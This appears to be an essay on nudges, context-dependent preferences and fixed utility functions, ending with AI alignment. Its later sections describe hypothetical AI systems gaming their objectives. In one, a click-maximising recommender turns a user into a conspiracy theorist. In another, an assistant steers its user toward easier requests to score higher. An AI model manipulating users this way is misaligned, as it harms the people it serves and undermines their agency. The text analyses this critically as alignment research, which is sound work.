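Field experiments provide some evidence about which ways of influencing people change their behaviour. In 2012, Eric Bettinger and colleagues reported an experiment with low-income American families who had come to a tax preparer's office. Some families got help filling in the student aid application with information from their tax returns, while others got only an estimate of how much aid they could receive. Among high school seniors, the help raised the share who completed two years of college within three years from 28% to 36%. The estimate alone had no detectable effect, so lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

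A default is the option people get if they do nothing. In a trial that Meredith Fowlie and colleagues published in 2021, an electricity company in Sacramento invited some households to join a tariff with higher prices at peak times, and enrolled others automatically but let them leave. About 20% of households joined when they had to sign up, while over 90% stayed when the company had enrolled them. More than 70% of households, then, would apparently have kept whichever tariff was the default. When enrolled automatically, these households also used less electricity at peak times.

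Defaults also strongly affect enrolment in pension plans. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of employees participated when an American company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had joined before the change. But in 2024, James Choi and colleagues studied nine pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because many people withdraw their savings when they change jobs.

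The effects of persuasion vary widely. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. But in 2016 they had reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers asked voters to recall times when others had judged them for being different. The Miami experiment measured attitudes in surveys, so we can't directly compare its effects with the enrolment rates in the default trials.

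Interventions are easier to compare when they have the same goal. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis of healthy-eating interventions in which making healthy food easier to get worked better than nutrition labels or attractive pictures. Romain Cadario and Pierre Chandon reported that interventions aimed directly at behaviour in such experiments had an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for appeals to feelings and 0.12 for information.

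### Publication bias

Meta-analyses can exaggerate effects if researchers are more likely to publish impressive results. Suppose an intervention really raises take-up by 2 percentage points. A small trial with a standard error of 3 points needs an estimate of nearly 6 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, the estimates readers see from such trials will be about three times too large. A bigger trial with a standard error of 0.5 points needs an estimate of only about 1 point, so its published results will be much closer to the true effect.

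In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this problem by collecting all the trials run by two of the largest Nudge Units in the United States. These teams help government agencies test nudges, which change how options are presented but leave people free to choose. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, but DellaVigna and Linos knew of only 16 trials that had been written up as academic papers.

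| | Academic journals | Nudge Units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| As a share of take-up without the nudge | 33.4% | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. The government teams mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, so we can infer little about defaults from the low average. Even an increase of 1.4 points could be worthwhile, since sending a better letter costs very little.

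Also in 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 studies of nudges. They first reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations and later corrected it to 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had an average effect of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for changes to the information people received. They found signs of moderate publication bias but still concluded that nudges were effective.

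Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and found an average effect of only 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. They found evidence against information having an effect on average, but the evidence on changing how a choice is structured was inconclusive. Effects also varied between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average is close to zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also objected to treating nudges as generally reliable.

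The corrected average depends on assumptions about how results went missing. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) applies a model that also includes p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their analysis until a result becomes significant. It estimates that p-hacking reduced the bias from selective publication in these data by 54%. This is possible because p-hacking can help studies with modest effects get published, when otherwise only studies with very large estimates would be. The model gives an average published effect of 0.53 with p-hacking and 0.96 without it. If the bias is the published average minus the true one, these figures imply a true average of about 0.17.

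In 2025, *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* cited several such findings to argue that nudges may be much less effective than their supporters had thought. But the Nudge Unit trials found a small but clear effect without relying on published results, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nudges do nothing. Averages over very different interventions are also a poor guide to any one of them. The electricity company's default raised participation by more than 70 percentage points, which publication bias could not plausibly explain in a trial of that size.

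### The day-care fines

Changing a situation can also change what people think they are choosing. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where staff had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for being more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

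The number of late parents rose over the next few weeks to about twice its original level, whereas the fine should have reduced lateness if parents cared only about money and convenience. The centres removed the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness did not fall back.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned their lateness into a service they could buy. Arriving late then became a different outcome, although the parents' attitudes to guilt and money might not have changed. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents might have worried that the centre would do something worse than fine them, such as refuse to keep their child, and learned from the small fine that it would not.

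In one explanation, the change alters what the act means to the person, as with the guest who avoids the largest slice of cake. In the other, it provides information, as with the restaurant customer who orders steak. Either could explain why lateness continued after the fine ended, because parents might still have seen it as acceptable or have remembered that the centre tolerated it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that fines generally backfire, because it covered only ten centres and one small fine, and a fine of 200 shekels might have made almost everyone punctual.

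### What changes in behaviour reveal about preferences

People's behaviour can change while their preferences stay the same. Someone enrolled in a pension plan by default may stay in it because she always wanted to save but never got round to signing up, because she assumes her employer chose sensibly, or because she has come to enjoy having savings. Her employer's records would look the same in each case. Only in the last case have her preferences changed, though her employer could also have changed them through persuasion.

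*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that nudges work better when people already want the option the nudge favours. This suggests that many nudges help people act on their existing preferences instead of giving them new ones. The review also reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't make them less susceptible to it. If that is right, such nudges differ from the influences that worry Colburn, which work only while they stay hidden.

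Researchers can look for lasting changes by removing an intervention. In the smartphone experiment described earlier, people continued to use their apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their habit had weakened. But the parents in Haifa also continued to behave differently after the fine ended, possibly because of what they had learned. A lasting change in behavior alone therefore doesn't show that preferences have changed.

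Asking people whether they approve of a change has a different weakness. Suppose an employer enrols half of its staff in a pension plan by default. A year later, those enrolled may be glad to have savings, while the others may be glad to have more to spend. If both groups' preferences have adapted to their defaults, their approval doesn't show which default was better for them.

The employer could learn more by then requiring everyone to choose again, with equal effort for either option. If people who had been in the plan were more likely to choose it, their year in it must have affected them. They might have acquired a taste for saving or discovered that they could live comfortably on less. To find out which, the employer could tell the others how their colleagues had managed and see whether they then chose the plan as often.

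## What follows for a utility function fixed in advance

Someone sets a fixed utility function in advance, and it then stays the same in every later situation. A trustee carrying out a dead man's instructions applies one, and so does a computer program that maximises a formula its designer wrote. The employer could ask the staff to choose again after a year, but the trustee can't ask the dead man anything, and the program may go on maximising the formula long after its designer has left.

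A utility function fixed in advance can fail because it leaves out a feature that matters in a new situation. It can also fail because its author inferred it from choices in one context and applied it in another, or because the preferences it represents change.

### A feature the author left out

Suppose a woman has a grocery service deliver one piece of fruit a day. When she signs up, an apple is worth 6 to her and an orange 5, so the service records these utilities and sends an apple every day. But each apple she eats in a week makes the next one worth half a point less, while an orange is always worth 5. Her seven apples are worth 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, a total of 31.5. Three apples and four oranges would have been worth 36.5.

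A function with more inputs can solve this problem. If *n* is the number of apples she has eaten that week, the service can give an apple the utility 6 − *n*/2. This function is still fixed, because the same formula applies every week.

The example is based on a post by Stuart Armstrong, *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. He adds that someone who wants apples today may wrongly expect to want them tomorrow, so asking her once won't reliably reveal the missing feature. She may also have a preference about her own preferences, such as wanting to follow her tastes as they change. The service could then aim to give her whatever she wants on the day, without having to know what changes her tastes. But its score would depend on her later wants, which it might be able to influence.

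Sometimes nobody could have known in advance what to add. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people begin life without a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet situations towards which they have no attitude yet. Any attitude they then form is a change in their values. In one of her examples, Clara at first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out deceiving people in other ways. A function based on her original idea would rate a misleading but literally true statement as fully honest.

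One could reply that only superficial values change. A man who learns to love poetry may have wanted pleasure all along and found a new source of it. Ammann's test is whether the change could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force. If both are possible, the child's hatred of violence doesn't determine the adult's utility function. The reply may be right about the man, but a designer who relied on it would need to know what his basic values were and how each new thing affected them.

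### Choices from the wrong context

The restaurant customer described earlier, who likes steak only if it is well cooked, orders fish when she thinks the chance of a good kitchen is only 0.3. Suppose a digital assistant has recorded twenty such dinners and concludes that she likes fish better than steak. It then orders fish for her in a restaurant where that chance is 0.9. She gets a meal worth 6, when the steak would have been worth 9.2.

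The assistant needs separate utilities for good and bad steak, but it can't infer them from the twenty dinners. Someone who valued steak at 4 however well it was cooked would also have ordered fish every time. So a richer function would help here only with new evidence, either from dinners in better restaurants or from asking her.

The same problem can affect AI systems trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, a statistical model learns to give higher scores to the ones people prefer, and developers train the system to produce responses that score well. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the people comparing responses usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Their answers show how well the response meets that criterion,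 not how good it is for the user overall, so the scores are unlikely to carry over to other contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to such scores in narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

The usual statistical model also rules out menu effects. It makes the probability of choosing *x* proportional to e^(βu(*x*)), where β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. The odds of choosing camera A over camera B are then e^(β(u(A) − u(B))), regardless of what other options are available. But in the camera experiment described earlier, adding a third camera shifted these odds towards B, which no fixed pair of utilities can explain.

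### Learning a utility that depends on the menu

A computer can instead learn a utility function that depends on the menu. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, start with a record of which options people chose from each of a collection of menus. They describe each option with a list of numbers, such as a camera's price and resolution. A neural network uses these data to estimate U(*x*, C), the utility of option *x* when C is the set of other options on the menu. It predicts that people will choose every option whose utility is above a threshold, which is also estimated from data.

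Menus come in different sizes, which is awkward for a network that expects a fixed number of inputs. One solution is to consider the other options one at a time:

U(*x*, C) = U₀(*x*) + the average of U₁(*x*, *y*) over every *y* in C

Here U₀(*x*) is a starting score and U₁(*x*, *y*) measures how much the presence of *y* favours *x*. The following numbers come from an example by Pfannschmidt and colleagues.

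| | Starting score | Effect of *a* | Effect of *b* | Effect of *c* | Effect of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option *a* | 0.1 | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Option *b* | 0.2 | 0 | | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the third option is *c*, then *a* scores 0.1 + (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6 and *b* scores 0.2 + (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. If it is *d*, *a* scores 0.4 and *b* scores 0.55, so their order reverses. For all four options together, the model predicts a score of about 0.43 for *a* and 0.63 for *b*, even if nobody has ever faced that menu. But this prediction assumes that options affect each other only in pairs, so it would leave out any effect that *c* and *d* had together but neither had alone.

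The other solution is to summarise the menu first. The network turns each option into one or more numbers, averages these across the menu, and scores every option against the average. If the numbers for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the menu of *a*, *b* and *d* and the menu of all four both average 3, so the model gives *a* and *b* the same scores on both menus. This is right only if the average captures everything that matters about a menu.

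Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, handle new menus by asking which familiar context they most resemble. In their version of the restaurant example, salmon scores 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the scores are reversed in good ones. If the menu suggests a 0.8 chance that the restaurant is good, steak scores 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62 and salmon scores 0.38.

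They also claim that no utility function of the form u(*x*, *c*) can represent such reversals, because an option and its context together make up the whole menu. This seems mistaken, because on a menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, "*a* alongside *b* and *c*" and "*b* alongside *a* and *c*" are different inputs, and the function in the table gives them different values.

In these models, the context is only the menu. A designer could add the weather or the identity of the host, but the model would learn their effects only from data in which they varied. It would also learn people's mistakes. If trained on the camera experiment, it would give camera B a bonus whenever the inferior third camera was present. A shop that wants to predict its sales needs that bonus, but a service that picks cameras for its customers should probably leave it out. The designer has to decide which effects to keep, because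 a mistaken shopper and a polite guest can produce the same pattern of choices.

### Context in a group's choice

Adding an option can change what a group should choose even if no member's preferences change. One way to combine people's utilities is to scale each person's from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best and add them up. Suppose two people prefer *x* to *y* and a third prefers *y* to *x*, so *x* has the higher total. Then a third option, *z*, is added. The first two people consider it far worse than either *x* or *y*, and the third considers it exactly as bad as *x*. Now *y* has the higher total, because the first two people's utilities for *x* and *y* are both close to 1.

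| | First two people (each) | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, without *z* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *y*, without *z* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*, with *z* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *y*, with *z* | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| *z* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without *z*, *x* wins by 2 to 1. With *z*, *y* wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about *x* and *y*. For the first two people, *y* is as good as a 90% chance of *x* and a 10% chance of *z*, so the difference between *x* and *y* matters much less to them than avoiding *z*.

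Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, think such information can be relevant. They cite an example from the economist David Pearce about five children in a kindergarten. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we count only how many children prefer each plan, the first wins by 4 to 1. But if each child's scale includes the possibility of being the one who dies, one extra toy is worth almost nothing. The first plan still scores 4, while the second scores nearly 5.

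Peitler and Schlag begin with five conditions on how a planner ranks options for a group. The ranking should satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, respect any preference that nobody opposes, and treat people alike. It should ignore people's preferences about options that aren't on the menu, and removing an option shouldn't change how the others compare. As in Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five.

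They therefore weaken one of the last two conditions to cover only comparable options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person would find some lottery over that set exactly as good as the option. In the example, the first two people think *z* is worse than both *x* and *y*, so *z* isn't comparable to them, and removing it may change the ranking.

If there are enough possible options, each weakening allows exactly one rule. If the planner must still ignore preferences about unavailable options, she has to scale utilities over the menu, as in the table. If removing an option must still make no difference, she has to scale them over every option possible in the setting, available or not. With that rule, *y* beats *x* whether or not *z* is on the menu, as long as *z* counts as possible.

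The choice of scale can matter in practice. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the amount people would have been willing to pay beyond the price, is higher with a single price ($82,500) than with separate prices ($71,250). Suppose there are as many students as adults, and each person's scale runs from a price at which they buy nothing to a price equal to the cost of production. Each group then scores 0.25 with separate prices. With a single price, adults score about 0.33 but students only 0.06, so separate prices are better on this scale.

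Scaling over everything possible gives the planner a fixed function, but she first has to list what is possible. Suppose she adds *w* to the list. The first two people think it is as bad as *z*, but the third thinks it is so terrible that *x* and *z* rise from 0 to 0.9 on the third person's scale. Then *x* scores 2.9 and *y* scores 2.8, so *x* wins again. The two rules give the planner no way to decide whether *w* is too far-fetched to count.

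### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

A system may also change the preferences in its utility function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving a person different utilities in different cognitive states. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, and the system's acts can move the person from one state to another.

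In the main example, a recommender system can either show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. At first, doing nothing is worth 10 to him and showing him a conspiracy theory is worth −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown another at 100 and not being shown one at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state. Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

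| | Judged by original Bob | Judged by conspiracy theorist Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A recommender that maximises clicks in effect uses the last column, because each click reflects what Bob wants at the time. It will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he will be satisfied with the result. Zinke's preference adjustment machine worked similarly, but here nobody has to intend the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that we can't tell from whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or achieves its goal by shaping what they want.

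Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Advice about Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at each step | Show | It can pay to change him |
| His final preferences | Show | It can pay to change him even in a single step |
| His initial preferences | Do nothing | If he began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one |
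| Those he would have had without the system | Do nothing | The system can't aim to improve on how he would have developed |
| His preferences at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Do nothing | There may be little else it can do |
| His current preferences about the next step only | Do nothing | Tricks that work immediately still pay |
| One set, selected by the designer | Depends on the set | The designer has to justify the selection |
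| All possible sets, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Do nothing | Inaction may be the only option left |

A system that relies on Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please, but it may still change him as a side effect. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even when he rated every further step at −10.

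Making the system more short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. Changing Bob benefits the system only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a shorter horizon would protect him. But a longer horizon may lead a system to avoid clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less.

A utility function that includes the context can give a system a reason to manipulate the context, because the system can sometimes score higher just by changing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose score depends on the instruction it has received. Suppose it averages 9 per request when a user asks it to check spelling and 4 when the user asks it to find flaws in an argument. Ten requests to find flaws would give it a total of 40. If it instead used the first request to persuade the user to ask only about spelling, it would score nothing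 on that request but could score 81 on the remaining nine.

They suggest avoiding this by making the system's preferences incomplete, an idea they take from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The assistant would rank two courses of events only if the user gave the same instructions at the same times in both. It would then have no preference between ten requests about arguments and ten about spelling, so it would have no reason to steer the user towards either. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

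### A fixed function over whole histories

Someone who favours fixed utility functions can reply that the function just needs to cover more, for example by assigning a utility to each complete history, including everything the system does and every change in the person's preferences. The history would then include how many apples the woman has eaten and the fact that the system changed Bob.

This reply is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring complete histories, there is an ordinary decision problem with a single fixed reward function and the same best policies. The proof includes the whole history so far in each state. The reward is zero at every step until the last, when it equals the score of the complete history.

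However, the designer still has to supply the scores. In the umbrella example, each day can be wet or dry and the walker can take her umbrella or leave it, so a day can go four ways and a 30-day month can go 4³⁰ ways, or about a billion billion. Nobody could score these one by one, so the designer needs a short rule, such as adding up daily utilities. Any short rule implies that many differences between histories don't matter. Adding up daily utilities for fruit, for example, would leave out how many apples the woman had already eaten. So the designer has to work out which features of the context are relevant.

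The designer can't infer the scores from behaviour alone, because of the emptiness objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a man buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to every other fits his behaviour perfectly. Dietrich and List's model avoids this problem only once someone has listed the properties that can matter.

When preferences change, a more detailed description may not help at all. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She dislikes the nudges at first, but exercise gives her energy and she becomes glad of them. Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same utilities as Bob, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender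 to influence Bob. No rule based only on the utilities and how they change can give both answers.

A function over histories can score nudges and conspiracy theories differently, but only if the designer has already decided which kinds of influence are acceptable. Making the person's current preferences part of the state doesn't remove the need for that decision. The most obvious way to use them is to judge each step by the preferences he has at the time, which is the rule that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

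### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a bare ranking of two options doesn't record, so the ranking is a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. A system could try to work out what that person would prefer if they were better informed, but this doesn't help when their values change and neither the old nor the new values are better informed.

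One proposal is that a system should follow norms suited to its role. A good assistant, for example, would be cautious about carrying what it learned about a person from one context to another. It would help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would also let her values develop without manipulating her, and refuse to help her harm others.

Roles may explain why Bob's and Diana's cases seem so different. Encouraging people to exercise is part of a trainer's job, but turning people into conspiracy theorists isn't part of a recommender's. It also matters how the trainer got that role. Diana may have signed up because she wanted someone to push her, or her health insurer may have installed the trainer without asking her. Norms written in advance can leave out such features, just as a utility function can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should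 negotiate the norms, but that doesn't settle what a system should do when people disagree about them.

### Do language models' preferences hold across contexts?

One way to give an assistant such norms is to train a language model on human judgements about good assistance. This will work only if the model also applies what it learns in contexts the training didn't cover. Researchers have begun to test how much language models' expressed preferences depend on context.

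*Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a method for comparing a model's stated preferences with those its choices reveal. The model first answers a general question, for example about taking risks, and then makes similar choices in more detailed situations. For risk, the method uses 6 general prompts and 39 detailed ones. If a model says it avoids risk but gambles when playing an investor, its general answer is a poor guide to what it will do.

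*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) estimates the utilities of five models from over 1.2 million pairwise choices made in five deployment contexts. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes from different areas of life were mostly stable across contexts. But utilities within more subjective categories changed a good deal, as did the exchange rates between outcomes (how much of one is worth a given amount of another). In a separate test with 15 countries and six traits, context also shifted each model's overall bias between the Global North and the Global South.

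As in the example of the walker's umbrella, a stable ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine a choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a model assigns 0 to its worst outcome and 1 to its best, and its middle outcome is worth 0.8 in one context and 0.3 in another. An even chance of the best or the worst has an expected utility of 0.5, so a system that used these utilities would prefer the middle outcome in the first context and the gamble in the second.

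Models also differ in how sensitive their choices are to the way a situation is described. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how often 30 models chose a long-term benefit over a short-term one, using eight descriptions of the situation. This share varied by more than 20 percentage points between descriptions in some models and hardly changed in others. The same description could also make one family of models choose the long-term benefit more often and another choose it less often.

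Some of this variation may be reasonable. Perhaps a model should be more patient when advising the head of a household than when advising someone with only himself to think about. To see how much of the variation is just instability, the researchers also swapped the order of the options and changed their labels from *a* and *b* to *x* and *y*. A change of labels gives an adviser no reason to recommend a different option. Most models gave almost the same answers after this change at some time horizons, but several model families were less stable at others.
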